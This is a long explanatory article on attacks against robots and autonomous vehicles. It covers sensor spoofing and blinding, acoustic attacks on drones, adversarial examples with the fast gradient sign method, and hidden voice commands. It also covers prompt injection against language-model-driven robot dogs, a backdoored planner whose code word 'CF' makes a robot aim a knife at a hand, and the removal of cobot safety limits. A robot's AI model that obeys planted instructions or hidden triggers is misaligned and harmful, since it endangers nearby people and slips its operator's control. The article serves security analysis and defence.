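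The researchers could not make a false object appear closer than 20 m, because their cables and circuits added a delay. That may still be close enough to matter, since a car on a motorway covers 40 m in little more than a second.

Distance is a bigger problem for the attacker. The laser could reach 100 m, but the detector also has to catch the lidar's pulses. At 100 m, neighbouring pulses are about 1.5 m apart and the detector is only 5 mm wide, so it would probably miss them. The lidar was also not connected to a car, so the experiment shows that the lidar reported false objects, but not that a car would have braked for them.

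Yan and colleagues did test whole cars. Parking sensors work like a lidar but use ultrasound, which is too high for people to hear. The researchers mostly drowned out the real echo with continuous ultrasound rather than imitating one. In the laboratory, some sensors reported an obstacle right in front of them and others reported nothing. The first kind treated any loud sound as an echo. The second kind treated the ultrasound as background noise and lowered its sensitivity to filter it out, so it also missed the real echo.

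When overwhelmed, the cars' sensors failed to report obstacles. While parking itself, the Tesla drove into obstacles it would normally have detected. A sensor that instead reported an obstacle when overwhelmed would stop the car, although an attacker could then keep the car from moving. Foam could hide an object without any electronics by absorbing most of the echo. Yan and colleagues note that a person in a fur coat also has to be closer for the sensors to detect them.

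For the radar test, the researchers parked the Tesla in front of a cart of laboratory equipment, which the dashboard showed as another car. The car symbol disappeared whenever they transmitted radio noise at the radar's frequency and returned when they stopped. They repeated this many times with the same result, but the Tesla and the cart were both stationary. The test also needed professional signal generators, so it would be much harder for a hobbyist to carry out than the attack on the parking sensors.

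### Blinding a camera

A camera adjusts to the brightness of a scene, but only within limits. If a light is too strong, part or all of the picture turns white. Petit and colleagues showed the driver-assistance camera a dashboard video and gave it a vehicle speed of 130 km/h. When they pointed a red laser at the lens, the system no longer detected the vehicle ahead.

They also tried sudden flashes, which leave the camera no time to adjust. In the dark, a small panel of infrared LEDs blinded it for about five seconds, and a driver would not have seen the light. Infrared had no effect on the camera that Yan and colleagues tested, probably because it had a better filter. Their red laser blinded that camera for about three seconds, and at less than half a metre it permanently damaged the camera's chip.

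Hitting a moving car's camera with a laser would be difficult. The beam that Petit and colleagues used was about 1.5 mm wide and the lens about 5 mm, so an attacker would need a device that tracks the camera. A second camera would make the attack harder still, because one narrow beam cannot hit both.

### How sound brings down a drone

A drone's flight computer uses a gyroscope to tell whether the drone is tilting or turning. In the cheap gyroscope chips that most drones use, a tiny mass vibrates constantly. When the drone rotates, the mass swings sideways and the chip measures how far. Sound at the mass's resonant frequency also shakes it strongly, and the chip then reports rotation when the drone is not rotating.

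Son and colleagues at KAIST in South Korea played tones between 100 Hz and 30 kHz to 15 models of gyroscope. Seven resonated. They built two drones with two of the affected models and attached a small speaker to each, 10 cm from the gyroscope. The first drone's software did not check whether the readings were plausible. It tried to correct the false rotation by driving the motors back and forth between their lowest and highest settings, and the drone fell.

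The second drone kept flying. Sound affected its gyroscope only for rotation around the vertical axis, and the drone also had a magnetic sensor that measured its heading. This second source of the same information probably kept the drone in the air, although nobody had installed the sensor as a defence.

An attacker will rarely be able to attach a speaker to the target. The researchers calculated that their speaker would work from about 17 cm. A powerful directional loudspeaker, producing 140 decibels at 1 m, would in theory work from about 38 m. They did not test this range, which depends on aiming accurately at a moving drone.

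A cheap barrier (foam, a paper box, or a sheet of plastic or aluminium) between the speaker and the gyroscope reduced the sound's effect to between 16% and 60% of its original size, depending on the axis. But a cover can also trap heat or disturb other parts.

### How tiny changes add up

A machine-learning model can misjudge an image even when the camera works perfectly. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often slightly, to cause such a mistake. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains how changes too small to notice can have a large effect on a model's output, and gives a quick method for finding such changes.

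Consider a very simple model that decides whether a picture shows a stop sign. It multiplies the brightness of each pixel by a fixed number, called a weight, and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here x₁ is the brightness of the first pixel, from 0 (black) to 1 (white), w₁ is its weight, and n is the number of pixels. If the score is above zero, the model classifies the image as a stop sign.

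An attacker who knows the weights can lower the score by making each pixel with a positive weight slightly darker and each pixel with a negative weight slightly brighter. If he changes every pixel by ε (epsilon) and the average size of a weight is m, the score falls by ε × m × n. For a picture of 100 by 100 pixels, n is 10,000. With an average weight of 0.01 and a change of 0.01 per pixel, the shift is

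0.01 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 1

Changing each pixel by only 1% of the range from black to white lowers the picture's score from 0.8 to −0.2, so the model no longer recognises the stop sign.

Random noise of the same strength shifts the score far less, because about half of its changes raise the score and half lower it, so they mostly cancel out. If all the weights are 0.01 in size, random changes would typically shift the score by about 0.01, a hundred times less than the attacker's changes. This is why a model can cope with rain or a grainy camera and still fail against someone who chooses each change deliberately.

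### The fast gradient sign method

The neural networks used in modern image recognition are more complicated than a single sum. But for a small enough change to the picture, a network's output changes roughly as a sum would, so the attacker can use the same trick.

During training, a program measures the network's mistakes with a loss function, J, which is high when the network gives a picture the wrong label. The program adjusts the network's weights to lower J. The attacker changes the picture to raise J, without changing the weights.

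To do this, he needs to know how J responds to each pixel. The gradient, ∇ₓJ, is a list with one number per pixel, g₁ to gₙ, that gives this response. If g₁ is positive, brightening the first pixel raises the cost. For small changes η₁ to ηₙ, the new cost is approximately

J + η₁g₁ + η₂g₂ + … + ηₙgₙ

Suppose the attacker may change each pixel by at most ε. Each term is then as large as possible when he brightens the pixel by the full ε if g is positive, and darkens it by the full ε if g is negative. Done for all pixels at once, this is the fast gradient sign method:

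x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

In this formula, x is the original picture and x′ the altered one. The sign function replaces each number in the gradient with +1 or −1 (or 0 if it is zero). The cost rises by roughly ε times the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in the gradient. Computing the gradient takes about as much work as one step of training, so the method is fast.

Goodfellow and colleagues altered images of handwritten digits to mislead a network that read them. They changed each pixel by up to 0.25, which is visible but leaves the digits easy for people to read. The network misread 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

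One explanation for why neural networks are vulnerable to attack is that they behave too much like simple sums. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this explanation and found that the networks behaved less like a sum in the direction of the attack than in a random direction, the opposite of what the explanation predicts. The attack method works, but that does not prove the explanation is right.

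### Do the changes survive a printer and a camera?

In these experiments, the researchers fed the altered picture directly to the model. Someone attacking a robot can usually only put something in front of its camera, and the camera may blur away the tiny changes.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio tested this with an office printer and a mobile phone in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016). They altered photographs of everyday objects, printed them, photographed the printouts by hand in ordinary indoor light and gave the new photographs to a widely used image classifier. They compared the fast method with two slower ones that build up the change in small steps. No pixel changed by more than 16 on the usual 0–255 scale. Each row of the table comes from 102 randomly chosen images.

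| Method | Altered files labelled correctly | Photos of altered prints labelled correctly | Photos of unaltered prints labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% |
| Many small steps | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% |
| Many small steps towards the least likely label | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% |

The classifier mislabelled about two thirds of the photographed prints that had been altered with the fast method. The alterations did not cause all of these errors, since it also mislabelled about a fifth of the unaltered prints. The method that was most effective on images fed directly to the classifier was the least effective on photographed prints, because printing and photographing mostly destroyed its very fine adjustments.

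An attacker can also choose which image to use. When the researchers used only images that had already fooled the classifier with high confidence, it correctly labelled just 5.1% of the photographs of images altered by the fast method.

The researchers knew every detail of the classifier, which an attacker often would not. But adversarial examples made for one model often work on another, and some of their printouts also fooled a phone app that used a different model. The researchers did not measure how often the printouts fooled the app.

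### Glasses and hidden voice commands

An attacker who doesn't need to hide the change can make it much stronger. Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016), in *Accessorize to a crime*, printed patterned eyeglass frames that let the wearer avoid recognition by face-recognition software or pass for another person. The pattern covered only the frames, but the researchers could change the colours there as much as they liked, and other people just saw a pair of glasses. Their main attack required full knowledge of the software. Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2019), in *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives*, later produced frames that were less conspicuous and worked more reliably. A home robot that recognises its owner by face could be misled in the same way.

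Speech recognition has a similar weakness. In *Hidden Voice Commands*, Carlini, Mishra and colleagues (2016) distorted spoken commands until people could not understand them but a phone still recognised them. According to Digital Trends, Google's assistant recognised a garbled "OK Google" 95% of the time, while people understood it 22% of the time. That was the attack's best-known phrase, and other commands did less well. Nextgov's *The Demon Voice That Can Control Your Smartphone* (2017) describes how, when reporters played the researchers' recordings from a laptop, the longer commands were often recognised as something else.

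The team made a second set of commands for an open-source speech recogniser whose code they could study. These sounded like white noise, and no listener could make out even half the words in any of them. But background noise disrupted the attack, so it would probably have failed in a busy factory or street.

These early attacks often depended on knowing the exact model or on using a particular microphone and speaker. Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues developed hidden commands without these limits in *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems* (2019).

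### Does a moving camera defeat the attack?

Kurakin and colleagues held the phone roughly straight in front of the page, but a car approaches a road sign from a distance, so the sign's size and position in the image change with every frame. Critics argued that an altered sign might fool the camera from one spot but would soon be read correctly from another. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) raises a similar doubt about the whole field, because most researchers had tested their examples only inside a computer.

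Attackers can plan for movement, though, by looking for a pattern that fools the model on average across many simulated distances, angles and lighting conditions, rather than in just one picture. Such a pattern is usually coarser and easier to see, but it doesn't depend on details the camera loses.

Evtimov and colleagues used stickers to make a model misread road signs. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) shows examples in which the attack succeeded every time. This handful of selected images shows that one pattern can work from more than one position, but not how often the attack would succeed in traffic. Other researchers 3D-printed solid objects that a model misidentified from several angles.

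*Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) avoids the problem by putting the pattern on the camera instead of the object. A nearly transparent sticker with a few carefully placed dots moves with the lens, so it has the same effect at every distance. The sticker made a model mistake a keyboard for a computer mouse from most positions. The attacker has to reach the camera, which is easy when a delivery robot stops on the pavement.

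So movement makes these attacks harder but doesn't rule them out. Their effect also depends on how the machine uses the image model's output. A car that combines many frames, a map and a lidar may not act on a sign that it misreads for half a second, and testing only the image model cannot show whether it would.

### Robots that take instructions from what they see and hear

Many newer robots use a language model, often one that also processes images, to decide what to do. The owner gives a task in ordinary words. The model receives the task along with input from the camera and microphone, then chooses the next action.

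If a model receives the owner's instructions and information about the robot's surroundings in the same form, it may follow a sentence on a poster as if the owner had said it. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection, and it requires no mathematics.

At GEEKCon, a Chinese security conference, researchers took over a Unitree robot by voice. At Black Hat USA in 2026, a team called BT6 demonstrated a related attack on a Unitree Go2 robot dog directed by two versions of Google's Gemini Robotics-ER model. According to *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека* (Antipov, 2026), the team used only the robot's own camera and microphone, without stealing a password or changing the firmware. Speech near the robot made it behave more aggressively, and in another test, an instruction placed in front of the camera sent it towards a person.

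BT6 described three ways such a robot can fail. It may move in a way that conflicts with its task or safety rules. It may take orders from the attacker instead of the operator. Or it may ignore, delay or misinterpret the operator's later commands because of input it received earlier. The third is especially worrying because an operator who notices the problem would naturally try to correct it with another command.

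Antipov gives no success rates, so the demonstration does not show how often the attack fails or whether it works on other robots. It does show that an attacker may need much less skill than Kurakin and colleagues, who had to compute a gradient, because anyone can speak to a robot or hold up a sign.

An attacker may not need a suspicious-looking instruction. In *Not an Accident*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) used ordinary task requests to steer a Unitree G1 humanoid into collisions, exploiting limits in its collision-avoidance software.

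### Why authentication and encryption don't stop false input

Petit told IEEE Spectrum, "If a self-driving car has poor inputs, it will make poor driving decisions." This can happen even if the carmaker encrypts and authenticates every message inside the car. If an attacker sends the lidar a false echo, the lidar measures it and reports an obstacle that does not exist. The braking computer correctly confirms that the message came from the lidar and that nobody altered it, but these checks do not show whether the obstacle is real.

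Sensors that emit a signal can use something similar to authentication. Petit and colleagues suggested that a lidar could vary the timing of its pulses unpredictably or skip some of them. If an echo arrives for a pulse that the lidar never sent, someone is interfering. An attacker could still wait for each real pulse and answer it, but because light takes time to travel, he could not make an object appear closer than his own equipment. Varying the timing is difficult in a lidar with a rotating mirror, and the researchers did not test the idea.

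Cameras and microphones record light and sound from any source, so they have no such option. A robot could obey only its owner's voice, but it would need another learned model to recognise that voice, and Abdullah and colleagues attacked speaker recognition too. Recognising the owner's voice also would not help against a written instruction.

### How well do the defences work?

The best-measured defence is adversarial training, in which engineers include altered examples in the training data with their correct labels. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained their digit-reading network this way, its error rate on altered digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise instead left the error rate at 86% to 90%.

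That is a large improvement, but the network still misread more than one altered digit in six. Its average confidence in those mistakes was 81.4%, so a robot could not catch them by looking for low confidence. The test also used the fast method, a fairly weak attack when the attacker can feed pictures directly to a model. In the experiments by Kurakin and colleagues, the strongest step-by-step method cut the classifier's accuracy to 1%, compared with 36% for the fast method. A network that resists the fast method may still fail against a stronger one, and reading digits is much simpler than interpreting a street.

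Comparing several sensors makes an attack harder, as the drone with the magnetic sensor showed. Petit and colleagues suggested lidars that use more than one wavelength, and cars that compare their measurements with those of other cars nearby. Sharing measurements creates a new weakness, however, because a hacked car could send false ones. Duke University's *WARNING* describes attacks even on systems that combine a camera with a lidar. A camera measures direction well but distance poorly, so false lidar points in line with a real car may still be consistent with the camera's image.

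For voice commands, Carlini and colleagues considered notifying the user, asking for confirmation, or training software to recognise distorted speech. A notification is useful on a phone, where the owner can cancel a message or a purchase, but less useful on a robot that has already moved. Asking for confirmation before a risky action would be safer, as long as the user answers through a channel the attacker can't imitate, such as a button.

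Robots that use language models can also be misled through their sensors. BT6's main conclusion was that designers can no longer treat cameras and microphones as mere sensors, because what they pick up can change what the robot does. A designer can tell the model to ignore instructions from strangers, but the model must then tell those instructions apart from the owner's. A speed limit in a separate controller, which the model cannot change, would still apply if the model made the wrong choice.

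According to Duke University's article, physical attacks are unlikely to affect many cars at once, unlike a flaw in a cloud service. This is true of a laser or a loudspeaker, which someone has to aim at one machine, but less true of a printed pattern or a written instruction, which anyone can copy and put up wherever robots running the same model operate.

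## When does a hacked robot become dangerous to people?

An attacker who takes over a robot or misleads its sensors has not yet hurt anyone. For an injury, five conditions have to hold at the same moment:

- The attacker has a way in, such as a network connection or a false sensor input.
- It lets him control the robot's movement, and not just read its data.
- The machine carries enough energy, or a dangerous enough tool, to injure someone.
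- The safety functions that should stop the robot fail, or the attacker has switched them off.
- Somebody is within reach.

A security flaw gives the attacker access and control, and sometimes a way to bypass the safety functions. Whether this endangers people depends on the machine and where it works. A hacked vacuum cleaner usually has too little energy to injure anyone, and a factory arm behind a locked fence has no one within reach.

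In May 2026, Sean Hollister, a journalist at The Verge, arranged a test in which all five conditions held. He lay down in front of a Yarbo, the yard robot whose shared root password Andreas Makris had found. Makris drove the 90 kg machine at him from Germany, about 10,000 km away, and stopped it as it began to climb onto his chest, according to Origo's *Tízezernél is több fűnyírót irányíthatnak távolról a hackerek* (2026). If someone had pressed the emergency stop, an attacker could have restarted the robot at once. Yarbo apologised and said it had switched off remote access while it repaired the flaws. Hollister was in danger only because he chose to lie there. Most adults could step out of a mower's way, but a toddler or somebody asleep on the lawn might not.

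The robot maker Universal Robots listed similar conditions in its *Safety Notice* (2026). It warned customers that a fault in some versions of its cobot software could make the screen show network services as switched off when they were running. Some of these services also accepted remote commands in manual mode, when an operator may be standing beside the arm. The operator could be hurt if a user had opened the network ports and an outside party then connected and moved the robot. The company considered this unlikely, since the ports are closed on delivery, and had received no reports of it happening. But it warned of "serious injury or death" and told customers to update.

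### How much difference does speed make?

The energy of a moving object is

E = ½mv²

where m is its mass and v its speed. For a robot arm, m is the effective mass, which is how heavy the arm feels to the person it hits. It depends on the arm's position, the joints that are moving and the load. Suppose it is 4 kg. At 0.25 metres per second, the arm carries

½ × 4 × 0.25² = 0.125 joules

and at 2 metres per second it carries

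½ × 4 × 2² = 8 joules.

At 8 times the speed, the kinetic energy is 64 times as great. A 4 kg weight would gain the lower energy by falling about 3 mm and the higher energy by falling about 20 cm.

The lower speed is a standard limit. OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, guidance from the US workplace safety regulator, gives 250 mm per second as the maximum for a robot in manual mode. People also have more time to get out of the way of a slow robot. In half a second, an arm travels 12.5 cm at the limit and 1 metre at 2 metres per second.

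A robot can injure someone even when the impact has little energy. OSHA distinguishes between a blow to a body part that can move away and pressure on one trapped against a fixed object. If a hand is trapped, the motors can keep pushing, so even a slow arm may crush it. A blade also needs little energy to cut. Universal Robots' *Safety Related Functions and Interfaces* warns that the company's safety system does not protect or monitor the tool on the end of the arm.

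The whole mass of a mobile robot moves, so a 90 kg mower travelling at half a metre per second has about 11 joules of kinetic energy, more than the fast arm in the example, even without counting its blades.

### Why a hidden change of mode matters

In automatic mode, a conventional factory robot works at full speed and a fence or scanner protects people. Someone programming or repairing the robot may need to work inside the fence with the power on. She switches the robot to manual mode, in which some of the usual protections may be inactive, and a low speed limit and an enabling device protect her instead. The device is a three-position switch, usually on the teach pendant, and the robot can move only while she holds it in the middle position.

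If an attacker secretly switches the robot to automatic mode, the operator may be standing next to an arm with 8 joules of energy when she expects 0.125. The false display on the ABB robot could therefore be dangerous, at least where no working guard or enabling device would stop the arm.

The 2026 fault in Universal Robots' software meant that the robot accepted remote commands in manual mode, so an attacker did not have to change the mode first. It is unclear from the notice whether the arm would have stayed below the manual speed limit.

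### Wires, fences and software limits

An attacker on the network can change software, but he cannot move a fence. Some protections therefore survive a break-in much better than others.

| Protection | How it protects people | What a network attacker can do |
|---|---|---|
| Fence | Keeps them out of reach | Nothing, though it does not protect people working inside |
| Gate switch wired to the motor power | Stops the robot when the gate opens | Cannot prevent the stop |
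| Wired emergency stop | Stops the robot when someone presses it | Cannot prevent the stop, but may be able to restart the robot |
| Scanner with a programmable safety computer | Stops the robot when someone comes close | May change the program, as on the MiR-100 |
| Speed and force limits stored as settings | Keep contact gentle enough not to injure | May raise the limits |
| Collision avoidance in the control software | Steers the robot away from obstacles | May lead the robot into a position it cannot escape |

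A good wired circuit also fails safely. For example, if someone cuts a wire in the emergency stop circuit of a Universal Robots arm, the arm stops.

Cobots usually work without a safety fence, and OSHA describes two ways to make contact with them harmless. The manufacturer can build an arm too weak or slow to injure anyone, or build a stronger arm and limit its speed and force with sensors and software. An attacker can't make the weak arm stronger, but the stronger arm usually works well below its full speed and load, and an attacker who removes its limits can run it at full speed and load.

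Engineers have traditionally run safety functions on separate chips with their own power and data connections. Texas Instruments (2022), which makes such chips, describes a trend towards combining safety and ordinary computing on one chip, with internal barriers between them. This saves space and money, but if the barriers fail, an attacker who breaks into the ordinary software may also reach the safety functions.

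Stopping a hacked robot is not always safe. A factory arm can usually stop without harming anyone, but the Raven II surgical robot halted when it received a false packet, and a halt in the middle of an operation may harm the patient. A humanoid that loses power may fall on someone nearby.

### How IOActive changed a cobot's safety settings

In August 2017, Lucas Apa showed that an attacker could remotely remove a cobot's software limits. IOActive's *Exploiting Industrial Collaborative Robots* (2017) describes how he combined six vulnerabilities in the UR3, UR5 and UR10 arms from Universal Robots, including missing authentication and a memory error. He broke into the controller over the network, replaced its safety settings, restarted it and moved the arm. The new settings removed the joint limits and the virtual walls that confined the arm, and disabled emergency buttons and sensors. In IOActive's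 video, the arm swings wildly.

Universal Robots protected the settings with a checksum, which the robot displayed on its screen. Installers often write this number on the machine so they can later see whether anyone has changed the settings, and OSHA recommends such comparisons as a quick check. But Apa worked out how to calculate the checksum, so the controller accepted his settings. He says he could also have made the altered settings produce the original number. He did not do this in the video, so an inspector who compared the numbers could have noticed the change.

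Apa developed the published attack using the manufacturer's simulator, which ran the real control program. He did not test the arm on a dummy or measure how hard it could hit. He relied on a study by a robotics laboratory in Montreal for his claim that a UR5 could fracture a skull even at low speed. The demonstration is strong evidence that an attacker could remove the software limits, but weaker evidence about the resulting injuries.

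Universal Robots told Bloomberg that it was constantly improving its products and that they "undergo rigorous safety certification", according to Fortune's *Popular Robots Have Security Flaws That Could Make Them Dangerous* (2017). This did not answer Apa, who had shown that an attacker could replace the certified settings. In a second statement, published in Drives & Controls' *Hackers ‘could turn collaborative robots into killers’*, the company acknowledged that people could misuse technology but saw no imminent threat. It did not address the individual flaws, which IOActive had reported in January and which were still unpatched.

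The problem lasted well beyond 2017. In July 2018 a US government advisory, CISA's *Universal Robots Robot Controllers*, reported fixed passwords and missing authentication in a later version of the software. It rated the severity 9.8 out of 10 and said an attack would take little skill. In an April 2022 statement included in a NIST vulnerability record, Universal Robots said version 5.10 had added a firewall and a way to encrypt connections. The manual for its newest software, Universal Robots' *Cybersecurity Threat Assessment*, describes separate passwords for administration, operating mode and safety settings, but warns that some communication interfaces still support neither authentication nor encryption.

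### Can ordinary requests defeat a humanoid's safety filter?

Apa had to break into the robot to change its limits. Bao and colleagues showed in October 2026 that an attacker might cause a collision without changing anything. They studied safety filters, programs that sit between a robot's planned movements and its motors.

A safety filter lets a movement through unless it would bring the robot too close to an obstacle. In that case, it looks for the most similar movement that is safe. In a simplified version, the filter calculates

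φ = d_min − d

where d is the distance to the obstacle and d_min is the smallest distance allowed. If φ is above zero, the robot is too close, and the filter accepts only movements that reduce φ at a rate of at least η (eta). The engineer has to choose η in advance.

If η is too low, the filter may not turn a fast arm away in time. Suppose the filter starts to act when the arm is 10 cm from an obstacle and can slow it by 5 metres per second every second. An arm moving at 0.8 metres per second needs 6.4 cm to stop, but one moving at 1.2 metres per second needs 14.4 cm and hits the obstacle. If η is too high, the filter may require a movement that the robot's joints cannot make, and so find no safe answer. The filters also plan only one step ahead, so they may avoid one obstacle by moving the arm into a position from which it cannot avoid another.

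The attacker in the study is an ordinary user, such as a restaurant customer or a hospital visitor, who gives the robot an extra task to do before it finishes the one it already had. Each task is safe from the robot's original position, but the extra task leaves the arm in a position from which the original task fails. In one example, the robot had to move its right hand from below an obstacle to a point on its left. After an extra stop to the right of the obstacle, the arm swung back too fast for the filter to prevent a collision. Raising η prevented this collision at first, but above a certain value the attack worked again.

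The researchers tested seven filters in simulation and found at least one working attack against each. They then repeated one attack per filter on a real Unitree G1, using only its upper body and a stationary obstacle, and all seven attacks worked.

They also wrote a program, SIREN, that searches for harmful extra tasks. In 125 simulated trials per scenario, which took about an hour on average, 65.5% of its attempts worked, compared with 35.2% of random ones. The abstract says that SIREN found three times as many attacks as the random search, but the totals, 3,277 and 1,760, give a ratio of 1.86. (The text also counts 35 scenarios and the table of results 40. The percentages fit 40.)

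These percentages do not show how often such an attack would work on a robot in use, because the researchers picked scenarios they knew were vulnerable. In the single-obstacle tests, they also chose where to put the obstacle. A failure could also mean the robot got stuck without hitting anything. The attacker had to know the filter's settings, the positions of the obstacles and the robot's next task, and the study left out errors in the robot's perception. Bao and colleagues say they do not know how common such vulnerabilities are.

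Their simplest defence is to refuse new tasks until the robot has finished those already scheduled. They also suggest a monitor that halts the robot after a collision, but it would have to do so without making the robot fall.

A team at Binghamton University tested a more direct attack on a wheeled robot directed by a language model. The researchers tampered with the model in advance so that a code word, "CF", would change its plan. When they asked the robot to slice an apple and added the code word, it picked up a plastic knife and aimed it at a plastic hand, according to the Ukrainian news outlet 24 Kanal. Koetsier (2026), in *Nightmare Humanoid Robot Scenario*, reports that the method worked nearly every time across several models. The attacker must be able to tamper with the model before the owner installs it. But a force limit would not help much against such an attack, because a real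 knife can cut a hand at low speed.

### What accidents show

Robots can kill and injure people even when nobody intends harm. *Robot hazards* cites US records of at least 33 deaths and injuries from industrial robots over 30 years, and a study that counted more than 100 accidents a year in Germany alone, so the US figure probably leaves out most of the less serious cases. In 2015 a robot at a Volkswagen plant in Germany killed a man who was helping to set it up.

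IOActive has repeatedly cited a woman's death at Ajin USA, a car parts factory in Alabama, as an example of what an attacker could cause. IOActive dates the death to 2015, but the date in official records is 18 June 2016. Regina Elsea, 20, entered a robot cell with three co-workers to clear a sensor fault, according to the U.S. Department of Labor (2016). The robot restarted and crushed her.

The accident did not involve a hacker. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Auto-Parts Manufacturing Company Sentenced in Worker Death Case*, nobody in the cell had cut the power to the machinery and locked it off, as the law required. In the 15 minutes before the accident, workers had entered cells without doing so at least five times in front of their supervisors. The company pleaded guilty and had to pay a $500,000 fine and $1 million to Elsea's estate.

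The case still partly supports IOActive's argument, because an attacker who can start a robot could cause the same movement. OSHA describes another accident in which a worker cleaned a sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. The sensor began working again and signalled the robot to continue, and the robot hit him. A hacker could have caused the same accident with a false signal. But locking off the power would have protected both workers from a hacker as well as from a fault.

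Robots in public places operate without fences, and nobody locks off their power when people come near. In 2016 a 300-pound (136 kg) security robot knocked down a 16-month-old boy in a Californian shopping centre and kept moving. He was not seriously hurt. Ten years later, a Unitree G1 robot kicked a small child in the stomach at a public show in China (Herda, 2026, *Robot kopol malé dieťa do brucha, incident vyvolal veľké obavy*). Neither incident was reported as a hack, but both show how easily a person can end up within a robot's reach.

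### What attacks on other machines show

Attackers have already used software to damage industrial machinery. Stuxnet, a program discovered in 2010, infected the controllers of uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. It changed the centrifuges' speed while showing operators recordings of normal readings, and probably destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. The researchers who attacked ABB's robot controller also altered the robot's movements and falsified a display, though in separate experiments and on a much smaller scale.

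Intruders got into a German steel mill's office network by sending deceptive emails to the staff, then moved to the production network. The attack left the mill unable to shut down its blast furnace. Germany's federal information security agency reported "massive" damage but did not name the mill, so outsiders have not been able to check the details.

In December 2015, attackers took over control systems at three electricity companies in Ukraine and opened circuit breakers, cutting off power to about 225,000 customers for several hours. Workers restored power partly by closing the breakers by hand. A wired stop protects someone beside a robot in a similar way, because it also works without the hacked software.

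None of these attacks is known to have injured anyone. They show that hackers can harm more than data, but they do not show how likely an attack on a robot is. Stuxnet in particular required resources and knowledge of the equipment that few criminals have.

### Has a hacked robot ever injured anyone?

In May 2024, strangers took over Ecovacs robot vacuums in several American cities. In Minnesota, they shouted racist insults at a family through a vacuum's speaker, and in Los Angeles, they used one to chase a dog around the house. Ecovacs said the intruders had used passwords stolen from other websites. Researchers had also shown that the PIN protecting the camera was easy to bypass, because only the phone app checked it, not the robot or the server.

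These intruders wanted to upset people and could move the robots, but a 5 kg vacuum travelling at 0.3 metres per second has only about 0.2 joules of kinetic energy. Its owners were safe from serious injury because the machine was weak, not because the attackers held back. Most robots with enough energy to kill are in factories, behind fences and on networks that are harder to reach. Yarbo's mower, however, was heavy, online and unfenced.

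Researchers and hobbyists revealed the DJI, Shark and Yarbo flaws and did not use them to harm anyone. There appears to be no public case of investigators tracing an injury to a hacked robot.

This doesn't prove that it has never happened. Investigators of a factory accident look for missing guards and broken procedures, and may never examine the controller for signs of a break-in. An attacker with root access could also delete the evidence. Still, ordinary causes explain the known accidents well, and a hidden series of attacks is unlikely. So far, hacked robots have posed a much smaller risk of serious injury than robots left on by mistake.

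### Spying, ransom and botnets

Most other harms require fewer conditions. To spy on someone, an attacker only has to break into the robot and read its data. IOActive found that attackers could make SoftBank's NAO and Pepper robots record sound and video and secretly send the recordings to an outside server, according to Fortune. A robot is more useful for spying than a fixed camera because the attacker may be able to drive it into another room.

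An attacker who wants a ransom has to make the robot unusable but does not need to move it. In 2018, a year before the Akerbeltz demonstration on a factory cobot, IOActive infected NAO and Pepper with ransomware in a demonstration at a security conference. The program disrupted the robots' work and disabled the factory reset that an owner would try. A business that uses Pepper to greet customers loses little data when ransomware locks the robot, but it loses the robot's work until someone repairs it.

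An attacker can also use a robot's computer to attack others. In 2016 a program called Mirai spread through cameras, video recorders and home routers by trying a short list of default usernames and passwords. Its operators combined hundreds of thousands of these devices into a botnet, a group of hijacked machines under common control, and used them to flood targets with traffic. That October, one such attack on the internet company Dyn made Twitter, Netflix and other large sites unavailable to many people. Robots with default passwords would be vulnerable to the same method. Their owners might not notice, since a robot could keep working normally during an attack.

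### Have researchers exaggerated the danger?

Robot makers and some journalists have accused security researchers of exaggerating. Alias Robotics, one side in this dispute, writes that when it presented Akerbeltz in 2019, people from Universal Robots discredited its work and said they knew of no flaws that affected safety.

Some of the publicity did invite that criticism. IOActive, which sells security services, accompanied its 2017 findings with a video in which a small NAO robot laughs maniacally and stabs a tomato with a screwdriver. The video shows that an attacker can make the robot perform a threatening movement, but it is weak evidence that the robot could injure a person.

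Apa replied that IOActive had contacted the manufacturers privately in January but most had not been forthcoming, so it had to go public to get the flaws fixed. He also thought that other people had probably found them already. Vera Mens of Claroty points out in SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes Industrial Robot Fleets to Hacking* that factory networks often lack internal barriers, so an intruder may not find it hard to reach a robot. This weakens Universal Robots' argument that company firewalls protect its robots.

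The critics are right that nobody has shown such attacks to be common, despite what headlines about killer robots suggest. But the researchers have the better argument when they say a remote command could seriously hurt someone, and by March 2026 Universal Robots was giving its customers the same warning.

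## Who has to fix the flaws, and what do the rules require?

When Universal Robots told its customers in 2026 to update their cobots, it had done its part of the repair, but the customers still had to install the update. Fixing a flaw often involves several companies. Component suppliers make parts such as the router, the operating system or the cloud platform, and the robot maker combines them into a product. In a factory, a company called an integrator usually builds the robot into a production line, and the operator then runs it for years. Security researchers, who mostly work for none of these companies, find many of the flaws.

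### Who is responsible for what?

Nigel Stanley of the testing company TÜV Rheinland describes the usual division of responsibility in Plant Engineering's *Cybersecurity required for safe IIoT robots*. Makers should consider security throughout the design and write firmware that is as secure as possible. Integrators decide what the robot connects to, and those connections can make a sound product insecure. Operators have to keep the plant secure for as long as the equipment runs.

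Component suppliers matter too, because a robot maker often can't repair the parts it buys from them. The HOBOT window cleaner, for example, uses a cloud platform called Gizwits, which also serves other manufacturers. While testing the platform with HOBOT's credentials, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues once received the technical description of another company's air conditioner. They could not repeat this, so it may have been a passing fault. If the platform does mix up its customers' data, only Gizwits can fix it. Industrial routers pose a similar problem. Maggi and colleagues counted 59 known flaws in the 12 brands they examined and found 6 new ones.

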